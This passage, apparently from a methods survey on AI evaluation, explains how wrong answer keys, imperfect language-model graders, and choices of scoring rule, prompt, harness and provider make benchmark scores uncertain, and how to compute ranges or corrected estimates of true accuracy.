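Corrections made a much larger difference on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reviews by outside experts and repeated attempts by several language models to check the questions, and left the final decision to their own experts. They accepted 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143, some only in the explanation accompanying the answer. GPT-5.2's score rose from 33.4% to 43.3% on the text-only questions, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on those with a revised question or answer.

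The other 689 questions remain uncertain after the audit because the experts disagreed or lacked the knowledge to decide. A reader who trusts only the verified and revised answers can therefore narrow a model's accuracy on all 2,500 questions only to a range 27.6 points wide.

Some corrections are debatable. One question concerned speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often the drafts would be accepted if both models were the same. The original key gave a rate below 1, because rounding differs between hardware operations. The revised key gives exactly 1, which is right in theory, though an engineer measuring a real system might prefer the original answer.

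Coding benchmarks usually have tests in place of an answer key, and a faulty test has the same effect as a wrong key. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from real software projects, which OpenAI selected in 2024 after three experts reviewed each candidate. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently. In 59.4% of them, the tests rejected working solutions. The tests for one task required a function name that the instructions never mentioned.

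Those flawed tasks make up about 16.4% of the benchmark. Tests that are too strict can only lower a score. If all the other tests were sound, the best score at the time, 80.9%, would be compatible with accuracy from 80.9% to 97.3%. But some models had memorized parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Some of the tests accept incomplete fixes, so the score can also be too high. AI agents working with a researcher identified this as the main fault in 4.1% of tasks, while software engineers put it at 9.4%. If only the tests for those tasks accept wrong solutions, a model that passes 80.3% of tasks has solved at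 least 76.2% by the first count and at least 70.9% by the second.

Language models now do much of this auditing. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answer keys of 612 medical questions, and a second reviewer, told to defend the published key, re-examined every objection. The reviewer upheld 125 of the 136 objections. Removing those questions raised the scores of all twelve models by two to three points but barely changed their order, since every model had been graded against the same wrong keys.

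Models had missed or disagreed on most of those 612 questions. Auditors often concentrate on such items because errors are common there, but they are then more likely to find marks that a model wrongly lost than marks it wrongly gained. *Jais 3* (2026), which introduces an Arabic-focused language model and audits its benchmarks, acknowledges that its method cannot detect faults in items that all the selected models answer correctly. *From Small to Large* partly addressed this by including 60 random questions that every model had solved. The RVL-CDIP review covered every page, so it could also find wrong labels that models had matched.

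*Jais 3* cites two earlier estimates of benchmark errors. In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten standard test sets. The other estimate, from 2025, is that 6.49% of questions contain errors in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. If all of those errors were wrong answer keys, a score of 90% on MMLU would be compatible with a true accuracy between 83.5% and 96.5%.

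### Repairing the key instead of reporting a range

When a wrong answer key can be repaired, fixing it is better than reporting a range. A corrected key gives every later model a more accurate score, whereas a range leaves the errors in place. But repair can take a lot of work, and the corrected key is rarely free of error.

The RVL-CDIP review took seven annotators about two years. Their agreement on a sample of 1,500 pages was 0.74, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The original benchmark didn't define its categories, so Larson and Leach had to write their own definitions, and they note that another team would draw some boundaries differently. The share of wrong labels in ImageNet is 11.1% according to one relabeling and 15.7% according to the other, and the two match on whether the label is right for only 86% of images.

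Automated audits are much cheaper. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang et al., 2026), five language models checked 50 bioinformatics tasks for less than $15. Together they found 83.3% of the faults that experts had identified. They also reported other faults, but nobody established how many were real, and the paper recommends that experts review them. Human review misses faults too. The same system found 12 in another scientific benchmark that had already passed several rounds of expert checking, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all of them.

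Older automated methods can do far worse. One of them, confident learning, trains a model on the benchmark's labels and flags the labels to which the model assigns a low probability. It found at most 22.8% of the wrong labels in the RVL-CDIP test set because the model had learned the same errors.

Checking a random sample of items takes less work than checking them all, and the result can be used to compute a range. A sample of 400 items is enough to estimate an error share of 10% to within about three percentage points. The sample should include both items that models got right and items they got wrong. Larson and Leach did this for RVL-CDIP before the full review, with 16,000 training pages, and their estimate was 0.7 percentage points below the later count.

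Even with a perfect new answer key, researchers cannot correct an old score unless someone still has the model or its predictions. Larson and Leach found no publicly available classifier for 26 of the 34 papers they surveyed, including the one that reported 98.8%. They had trained LayoutLMv3 themselves, so they could rescore it, and its accuracy was 94.6% on the 36,446 pages with usable labels. Its original score of 94.8% alone would have narrowed this accuracy only to between 91.1% and 100%. They recommend that researchers who cannot release a model at least publish its prediction for each test page.

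## Language models as graders

A score can be wrong even when the answer key is perfect, because the grader can make mistakes when comparing outputs with the key. Essays, advice and long chains of reasoning may have no key. Evaluators often use a language model as the grader, and then nobody observes how many outputs are actually correct.

Two error rates connect the score to accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect outputs that it rejects:

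score = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

A grader with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70% accepts 95% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. If a model gets 800 of 1,000 outputs right, the grader accepts 760 of those and 60 of the wrong ones, for a score of 82%. If the model gets only 400 right, the grader accepts 380 correct outputs and 180 wrong ones, for a score of 56%, which is 16 points too high. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that imperfect graders in general overstate accuracy when it is below some level and understate it when it is above that level. For this grader, the level is about 86%.

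### What the marks reveal on their own

Chen and colleagues have a short proof that a grader's marks alone leave accuracy anywhere from 0 to 100%. Let w be the score, and suppose that the grader accepts correct and incorrect outputs equally often. Its sensitivity is then w and its specificity is 1 − w, and the formula becomes:

accuracy × w + (1 − accuracy) × w = w

This holds for every accuracy, so a score of 85% could come from a model that is always right or one that is always wrong.

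The same argument covers any number of graders. Suppose the evaluator records the full pattern of marks on each output, such as two acceptances and one rejection. The frequency of each pattern is an average of its frequencies among correct and incorrect outputs, weighted by accuracy. If those two frequencies are equal for every pattern, every accuracy fits the records.

Few evaluators would believe that their grader is this bad, but they need outside evidence to rule it out. They can't rule it out by assuming that the grader is at least as likely to accept a correct output as an incorrect one, because a grader that accepts both with equal probability satisfies that assumption. More data does not help either. Chen and colleagues show that if a method always returns an interval, and that interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time whatever the graders' errors, then it must return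 the whole range from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time.

### Panels of graders

A panel of graders would be informative if its members made their errors independently. Any tendency to agree would then have to come from the correct answers, and an evaluator could work out all the error rates from the pattern of agreement among three graders that are better than chance. Dawid and Skene published a method for this in 1979. Chen and colleagues do not assume independence, because language models may make the same mistakes.

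Recent measurements support that decision. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. If the models had erred independently, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items, but with independent errors the expected number is less than one. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

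People disagreed about many of these items, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. But Kohli's calculation already allows for differences in item difficulty, which explained only a small part of the shortfall. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the shortfall.

A panel of n graders whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent graders, according to a formula from survey sampling. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, nine graders are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar graders could be equivalent to more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

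Better graders may share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better response in each of 400 pairs. The models averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent graders. Adding weaker models to a panel of leading ones made it more independent, but the three leading models alone had a more accurate majority vote.

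An evaluator needs true labels for some of the items to compute these correlations. Without those labels, the evaluator can't tell whether graders agree because they are right or because they share a mistake. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), graders agreed with one another more than with the reference labels on all seven tasks that used a rating scale.

### Bounds from minimum error rates

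Chen and colleagues narrow the range with outside evidence about the grader, such as earlier checks showing that its sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b.

The grader accepts at least a share a of the correct outputs, so the score w is at least accuracy × a. Dividing by a gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, the grader accepts at most all of the correct outputs and at most a share 1 − b of the incorrect ones. The score is therefore at most accuracy + (1 − accuracy)(1 − b), and rearranging gives:

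(w + b − 1)/b ≤ accuracy ≤ w/a

The interval excludes values below 0 or above 100%. Its bounds are sharp because accuracy can equal either one. Accuracy equals the lower bound if the grader accepts every correct output and a share 1 − b of the incorrect ones, and the upper bound if the grader accepts a share a of the correct outputs and no incorrect ones.

If a language model grader gives a score of w = 85%, and its sensitivity is at least a = 95% and its specificity at least b = 80%, then accuracy lies between 81.3% and 89.5%. The upper bound exceeds the score by w(1 − a)/a, and the lower bound falls short of it by (1 − w)(1 − b)/b. Sensitivity therefore matters most when the score is high, and specificity when it is low.

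Chen and colleagues apply the bounds to 1,000 texts that three language models had labelled as toxic or not. Experts had settled the true labels, and 65.0% of the texts were toxic. "Toxic" takes the place of "correct" in the formulas:

| Grader | Share labelled toxic | Sensitivity | Specificity | Feasible set for the true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 79.5% | 87.1% | 49.7% to 70.7% |
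| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 66.2% | 84.9% | 39.1% to 73.0% |
| Claude-2 | 27.2% | 34.5% | 86.3% | 15.6% to 78.9% |

The true share has to lie in all three ranges. GPT-4's range falls inside the other two, so the other graders don't narrow it further. Chen and colleagues also searched for a narrower range using the frequency of every pattern of labels, but got the same result. A more accurate grader, with a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, would have narrowed the range to between 61.6% and 66.8%.

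Many evaluators store only the number of votes each item received. This discards the information about which grader cast them, so the evaluator has to work with the graders' average error rates:

| What the evaluator keeps | Error rates as measured | Error rates at their lower confidence limits |
|---|---|---|
| Each grader's labels | 49.7% to 70.7% | 46.8% to 74.4% |
| The number of votes | 34.8% to 73.1% | 30.8% to 78.8% |

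The right-hand column allows for sampling error in a and b. For GPT-4, it replaces 79.5% and 87.1% with 75.5% and 82.3%.

Every range in both columns takes the error rates and the share labelled toxic from the same 1,000 texts. This shows how the method works, but an evaluator who already had true labels for all the texts would not need it. Chen and colleagues recommend measuring a and b on a separate sample and allowing for sampling error in w. In a case closer to ordinary use, they applied the method to another 28,194 texts that had only vote counts. Assuming the graders behaved the same way on both sets, they used the average error rates from the first 1,000 texts and got a range of 55.4% to 100%.

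Agreement between graders is useful once someone has checked how reliable it is. Suppose the graders unanimously accept 70% of outputs, and checks show that at least 95% of those outputs are correct. Accuracy is then at least 0.70 × 0.95, or 66.5%. The check matters because graders can agree and still be wrong, as when all three models labelled 4.3% of the non-toxic texts as toxic.

Asking one grader the same question several times can also narrow the range, if its error rates have known limits. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, a grader judged each item five times, and the true share of positive items was 65%. Under the assumption that the grader was right at least 70% of the time on both positive and negative items, its average answer gave a range of 38.3% to 81.2%. Using how often it gave zero, one, two or more positive answers per item narrowed the range to 47.9% to 78.4%.

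### The exact correction

An evaluator who has measured the grader's error rates may see no reason to report a range. If sensitivity is exactly a and specificity exactly b, only one accuracy can produce the score:

accuracy = (w + b − 1)/(a + b − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. For GPT-4 on the toxicity data, it gives 0.433/0.666, or 65.0%, which is the true share. When a, b and w all come from the same sample, the formula must return that sample's true share, so the match is not evidence that the correction works on new data. The formula also returns the true share, apart from rounding, for the much weaker Claude-2.

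The denominator, a + b − 1, measures how well the grader separates correct outputs from incorrect ones. It is zero when the grader accepts both equally often. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes this case, which produced the feasible set of 0 to 100% above. When the denominator is small, the correction greatly magnifies any error in w, a or b.

Lee and colleagues derive a confidence interval that allows for sampling error in all three. In simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 human-labelled items, it contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while the usual interval around the raw score almost never did. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship in reverse to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate the grader reports. If a grader catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successes, a true failure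 rate of 5% corresponds to a reported rate of 13.5%.

### Checking a random sample by hand

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, also gives a single estimate and does not require known error rates. The language model grades all the outputs, people grade a random sample of them, and the evaluator adjusts the overall score by the average difference between the human and model grades in the sample.

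Suppose a grader accepts 85% of 10,000 outputs. People check 400 at random and overturn 28 of its acceptances and 12 of its rejections. The grader accepted 16 more of the 400 than people did, or 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 81%. Its 95% interval is about ±3.2 points, compared with ±3.9 from the 400 human labels alone.

The method works no matter how bad the grader is or what kinds of error it makes, because the random sample contains those errors in the right proportions. Accuracy is therefore point-identified, and only sampling error remains. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) used the method to compare models, combining a few human preferences with many from a language model and reporting the set of ranks each model could hold.

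The savings in human labour can be small. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that such methods cannot reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half if the grader is no more capable than the tested model. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which the exact correction is more precise than using the same human labels directly. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even with unlimited machine grading. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes between pairs of responses, met the condition.

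Human labels can also be wrong. Three people also labelled the toxicity data, and each matched the experts on 84% to 86% of texts, barely more often than GPT-4. They called 53.6%, 62.7% and 60.1% of the texts toxic. If any one of them had supplied the human labels, prediction-powered inference would have converged on that person's figure rather than 65.0%. For some outputs, such as a long proof, an evaluator may not find anyone who can supply reliable labels at a reasonable cost.

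Evaluators often save money by reusing labels from an earlier model, but prediction-powered inference can then fail even if the grader has not changed. For example, if a grader has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity and the earlier model was 75% accurate, the grader's false acceptances and false rejections cancelled exactly, so the average difference between its grades and the labels was zero. If the new model is 50% accurate, the grader accepts 60% of its outputs, and an adjustment of zero leaves the estimate at 60%. The exact correction gives 50%, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it, but it depends on the grader having the same sensitivity and specificity for both models.

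### How far error rates shift

That assumption often fails. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two language models grade the reasoning of two smaller ones, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro. The graders saw the question and the reasoning, but not the final answer, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. These are the rates for one grader, Gemma 4 31B:

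| Subject | Sensitivity on Gemma 3 | Sensitivity on Qwen 2.5 | Specificity on Gemma 3 | Specificity on Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 87.8% | 91.9% | 76.4% | 75.2% |
| Biology | 74.6% | 97.5% | 43.5% | 55.3% |
| Law | 76.8% | 85.0% | 62.4% | 63.7% |
| Engineering | 47.5% | 51.2% | 89.1% | 91.5% |

In engineering, the grader rejected about half of the correct reasoning. In biology, it accepted nearly all of Qwen's correct reasoning but only three quarters of Gemma 3's, a gap far larger than sampling error. The other grader, Mistral Large, accepted 72.3% of Gemma 3's law answers, although only 33.4% were right. Both graders had to work out the answers themselves, so graders with a reliable answer key should do better.

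Large shifts also occur in other settings. The three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested were 92% accurate on their main dataset but 71% accurate on one about the safety of responses. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports accuracy of 94% to 98% on items where the reference judgments nearly agreed, but 62% to 66% on ambiguous ones. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026), a grader of database queries had an agreement score of 0.42 on typical cases but 0.04 on hard ones (chance agreement would score 0). Removing one misleading part of its input raised the score on hard cases to 0.37.

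The direction of the errors also varies. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of the errors by the three best small graders were acceptances of wrong answers. In Fiedler's study, Gemma 4 31B erred mainly by rejecting right answers when it graded engineering. The prompt can also change the balance of errors. One grader in *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether responses respect human rights, missed about 14 violations for every false alarm under one prompt, 20 under another and 5 when the prompt included examples.

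*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why a grader's error rates differ between tested models. The study used one model's answers to grade the others. A grader that makes the same mistake as the tested model accepts the wrong answer, so specificity falls when the two are similar. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Graders therefore overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger models by marking their correct answers wrong. The understatement is a particular problem when the newest model is better than any available grader. Kim and colleagues advise measuring error rates separately for each pair of grader and tested model.

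### Using error rates from another model

Fiedler tested what happens without that precaution. The table shows Gemma 3's estimated accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Exact correction with Qwen's error rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
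| Exact correction with each model's own error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered inference with each model's own labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, correcting with borrowed error rates was worse than not correcting at all. The corrected estimate put Gemma 3 far behind when it was actually ahead, and the interval excluded the true difference. Using each model's own error rates made the interval too wide to be useful, because the grader barely distinguished Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Prediction-powered inference got the direction right but overstated the difference. In mathematics, the two models' error rates were similar enough that sharing them looked safe, but the borrowed correction still showed a clear difference between models that performed almost equally well.

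Bounds fail in the same way if a and b are not true minimums for the tested model. Mistral Large accepted 69.9% of Gemma 3's biology answers. Setting a and b to the rates measured on Qwen, 98.8% and 39.5%, puts Gemma 3's accuracy between 23.8% and 70.7%, but its true accuracy is 76.6%. The rates measured on Gemma 3 itself give a range of 13.5% to 93.7%, which contains the true accuracy but is too wide to be very informative.

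### Limits on both sides of the error rates

Evaluators usually know more than a minimum for each error rate and less than its exact value. If sensitivity lies between a₁ and a₂ and specificity between b₁ and b₂, the bounds are:

lowest accuracy = (w + b₁ − 1)/(a₂ + b₁ − 1)

highest accuracy = (w + b₂ − 1)/(a₁ + b₂ − 1)

These bounds hold when the score is between 1 − b₁ and a₁. Setting a₂ and b₂ to 1 gives the bounds of Chen and colleagues, and setting a₁ = a₂ and b₁ = b₂ gives the exact correction. If each of GPT-4's error rates on the toxicity data could be up to five points above or below its measured value, the true share is between 57.5% and 72.5%, instead of the single value of 65.0%.

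*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) also places limits on the grader's error rates, but reports the single most likely value within them. It sets the limits using a small human-labelled sample of the tested model's outputs. The method adds some bias but reduces random variation. Its average squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods, and a version with separate limits for outputs the grader was more and less confident about did better still. The gains were largest when there were few human labels. Without any human labels for the tested model, evaluators would have to get the limits from elsewhere.

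Those limits should be wider when the earlier evaluations are less similar to the new one. Suppose Gemma 4 31B accepts 75% of a new model's answers in mathematics. Its lowest rates in that subject, 87.8% for accepting correct answers and 75.2% for rejecting wrong ones, give a range of 66.8% to 85.4% for the share of answers that are correct. If the subject is unlike any that Fiedler tested, it would be safer to use the lowest rates across all four subjects, 47.5% and 43.5%, which give a range of 42.5% to 100%. Even these rates may not be low enough for a new subject or model.

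A second grader provides a partial check on borrowed error rates. If the two graders' ranges do not overlap, and sampling error cannot explain the gap, at least one of the assumed minimums is wrong. But the ranges can overlap even when both miss the true value. With error rates borrowed from Qwen, Gemma 4 31B gives a range of 39.8% to 68.4% for Gemma 3's accuracy in biology, which lies within Mistral Large's range of 23.8% to 70.7%. Both ranges miss the true value because both graders rejected about a quarter of Gemma 3's correct reasoning. Human labels for a sample of Gemma 3's outputs would have revealed the problem.

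## Choices of prompt, tooling and scoring rule

Even with every output, a correct answer key and a reliable grader, an evaluator can face several possible scores, because there may be more than one reasonable way to run or score the evaluation. TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office tasks for AI agents, gives partial credit for reaching checkpoints within a task. Qin and Tong compared two published runs on the same 34 tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 earned 36.3% of the credit on average and Claude Sonnet 4 earned 21.6%, but Sonnet finished five tasks and Haiku finished four. Which run was better depends on whether half-finished work is worth anything to the user, and running more tasks of the same kind would not settle that.

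### Collecting the answer under every admitted specification

To turn this into a feasible set, the evaluator lists the specifications that count as reasonable and asks a question, such as "Which model wins?" or "Is the score above 80%?" The set contains every answer that at least one listed specification gives. If the question is "Which run was better?", the set for TheAgentCompany contains both runs.

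Adding a specification to the list can enlarge the set but never shrink it. The set also depends on how detailed the question is, because specifications can agree on the winner and still disagree about every place below it. Qin and Tong therefore report separate answers for the score, the winner, the full ranking and each pair of models, instead of calling a result robust or not robust.

### Five scoring rules for the same attacks

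Their most detailed example uses AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can hijack AI agents. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against three models, so lower is better. The attack outcomes are the same throughout, and only which runs are counted and how they are averaged changes.

| Scoring rule | Status | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
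| Published rule, attacks pooled | Agreed | 1.1 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| All available runs, attacks pooled | Agreed | 1.1 | 14.1 | 27.2 |
| Average over task groups, shared runs only | Disputed | 1.5 | 26.7 | 30.7 |
| Only runs where the model completed the user's task | Disputed | 1.3 | 32.0 | 19.7 |
| Worst task group | Disputed | 3.8 | 66.7 | 57.1 |

The published scoring rule ranks Gemini ahead of GPT-4o-mini. Counting only the runs in which the model also completed the user's task reverses the order. Both rules are defensible. The first measures how often attacks succeed overall, while the second focuses on attacks that a user might not notice because the requested work still got done.

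Claude comes first under every rule because its highest rate, 3.8%, is below the lowest rate of either rival, 14.1%. The same system can also come first under every rule without such a gap. In a benchmark of programs that build machine-learning models automatically, H2OAutoML's quality score was 0.84 under one rule and 0.64 under another, while autosklearn's was 0.83 and 0.61. The two programs' score ranges overlap almost completely, but H2OAutoML was ahead under all five rules. The overlap does not affect the ranking, because a fair comparison applies the same rule to both programs.

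Qin and Tong keep agreed and disputed rules apart because mixing them would hide the source of a disagreement. The two agreed rules fix the full AgentDojo ranking. Allowing the disputed rules as well makes the order of Gemini and GPT-4o-mini uncertain but leaves Claude first. The paper's abstract describes both of the conflicting rules as documented, but its detailed records list the second as one that Qin and Tong proposed during the audit. This makes the reversal less troubling for the published ranking.

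Some alternatives do not belong on either list. Converting a 1-to-5 rating into a percentage changes the units but not the result. Toxicity and sentiment scores measure different properties, so a gap between them is not uncertainty about either. A faulty scoring program should be fixed rather than listed as an alternative.

### How many published claims can be rescored

This method requires the original outputs, which evaluators often do not publish. Qin and Tong examined a fixed version of Inspect Evals, a community collection of benchmarks for Inspect, testing software from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs. They could analyse only 14 of 124 evaluation units because the other 110 lacked the evidence needed to reconstruct a published claim.

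Qin and Tong give the reasons for 103 of the 110. In 47 cases, they could not match the published material to a specific version of the benchmark and its outputs. Another 35 lacked stored outputs from several models on the same items, and nine lacked the decisions of a language-model grader. The other 12 had various problems, such as no stated rule for unfinished runs.

Most of these benchmarks can still be run, but a new run produces new outputs, which cannot show which scores the old outputs supported. Publishing the original outputs would often take little storage. The images for MMIU, a test of reasoning over several pictures, take up about 25 gigabytes, but a small file with each model's answer to each question would be enough to rescore the models.

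The figure of 14 out of 124 describes one collection at one moment and does not measure how often scoring rules disagree. Qin and Tong also drew ten units at random and could analyse three of them. The agreed rules gave more than one winner in all three, including TheAgentCompany, but three cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is.

### Faults and defensible choices in cybersecurity benchmarks

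*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby et al., 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks using ten models. Of the 72 settings it checked, 44 could not be reproduced from the documentation alone. Changing a single setting sometimes changed a model's score by more than 80 percentage points, but many of the largest changes came from faults. One benchmark limited outputs to five tokens (word fragments), but the service hosting GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. GPT-5.4 still scored 0.3% because the error messages happened to contain some of the right letters. With a limit of 16, it scored 81.4%. The 0.3% does not belong in a feasible set because nobody would defend the setting that produced it.

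Berriche and colleagues identify four choices for which the alternatives are defensible: how to extract the answer from an output, whether to count unreadable outputs, whether to give partial credit, and whether to grade the model's written answer or the probabilities it assigns to the answer options. The last of these reversed two models on RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions:

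| Model | Written answers | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 45.7% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 85.9% | 59.2% |

Even a defensible scoring rule can give absurd results when something else in the evaluation has gone wrong. On a task of classifying software flaws, Gemma-4 produced two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct. Its score was 100% if unreadable outputs were dropped and 0.2% if they counted as wrong. With the audit's standard settings for prompts, generation and answer extraction, it scored 70.9%. Reporting a range from 0.2% to 100% would have been less useful than fixing the problem.

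Under those standard settings, nine of the ten models moved at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. Some of the changes fixed faults and others replaced defensible choices, so the shifts overstate how much rankings depend on defensible choices alone.

### Prompts

A new scoring rule can be applied to existing outputs, so any difference in the score comes from the rule, whereas a new prompt requires running the model again, which adds sampling error. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that the open model gpt-oss had average scores from 74% to 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond across different prompts and temperatures (a setting for how random the outputs are). The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs with the same settings varied about as much.

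In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered test questions without changing the right answers, and measured the largest drop each kind of change caused, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Typos and similar word-level changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by as much as 6.5 points, and the score of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by as much as 9.3. Paraphrases lowered Opus's score by only 0.4 points but GPT-5's by 5.7. A single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Each condition was run once, so some of this variation may be chance.

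Whether these changes count as alternative specifications depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. For example, an evaluator has no reason to add typos when measuring a model's knowledge, but has good reason to add them when measuring how well the model will serve hurried customers, which is a different quantity.

The effect of a prompt also depends on the scoring rule. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when they scored it by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points, but it fell to half a point when a language model graded the written answers instead. The agreement between model rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement.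 On a mathematics benchmark, rule-based scoring was as stable as grading by a language model, because the program could recognise equivalent expressions. Rigid scoring can therefore cause much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts.

Average scores can stay stable while results on individual questions change. When people graded a sample of the answers, only 52% of GPQA Diamond questions had the same result under all 12 templates, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge. Because the prompt and the scoring rule interact, an evaluator who varies them one at a time instead of testing combinations may miss the most extreme scores.

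### Harnesses and providers

For agents, the harness often matters more than the wording of the prompt. Epoch AI reports that switching the harness changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. These figures concern older models and a benchmark that OpenAI no longer recommends. They also predate Epoch AI's February 2026 upgrade to its harness, test environment and token limits. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the upgrade improved scores significantly, and the default chart now leaves out earlier results.

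*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a larger gap on a 50-task version of the benchmark, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks with SWE-Agent, a harness built for programming, and 34% with a general-purpose one. Here too, whether both scores belong in the feasible set depends on the question. A general-purpose harness is a reasonable choice for studying general assistants, but a poor one for measuring how well a model can program.

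Other studies find smaller effects. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares many benchmarks and reports that differences between models were 5.2 times as large as differences between harnesses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that for open-weight models the harness affected cost more than accuracy. The average effect of a harness can be small even when particular combinations of model and harness matter. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models and seven harnesses on 274 tasks, Kimi K3 with Claude Code scored about seven points lower than the averages for that model and that harness would predict.

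Some reported harness effects are partly noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of three models with four harnesses on 15 customer-service tasks. Changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score by as much as 27 points, or four tasks, but random variation in a single run was about 13 points, or two tasks. Four identical harnesses would probably have produced different scores too, so the gap between the highest and lowest score overstates the harness's effect. With so few tasks, the evaluator needs repeated runs before treating the gap as a range over specifications.

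Epoch AI considers the provider, the company whose servers run the model, the largest source of variation in scores, especially for open models. It ran the same models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, and every model's score varied. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, cut answers short or allowed fewer tokens than advertised. One ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so all three levels performed alike. As with timeouts, a researcher studying the model should repair these faults or treat them as missing results, while a customer choosing a provider should count them as failures. The customer has an exact score for each provider and no reason to combine the scores into a range.

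### Who chooses the specifications

One objection to these ranges is that their width depends on which specifications someone chose to include. The range for missing results, by contrast, follows from arithmetic, since anywhere from 0 to 60 of 60 missing answers could be right.

Qin and Tong show that the result can depend on which scoring rules are listed. They compared three versions of a search method on finding scientific papers relevant to a claim. The same version won under each of five common measures of search quality when each measure had one cut-off for how many results to examine. They then applied each measure at five cut-offs, giving 25 rules. Any of the three versions could then win, and no pair kept the same order under all 25. Qin and Tong did not endorse all 25 rules, and few users would, because someone who reads only the first ten results has little reason to care whether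 the hundredth is relevant.

The objection holds for claims of agreement. "The same model wins under every rule" covers only the rules on the list, and a rule the evaluator left out could give a different winner. The objection is weaker against claims of disagreement. If two rules give different results, then the result depends on the rule, and adding more rules cannot change that. A critic has to argue that one of the two rules is unreasonable or is meant for a different question.

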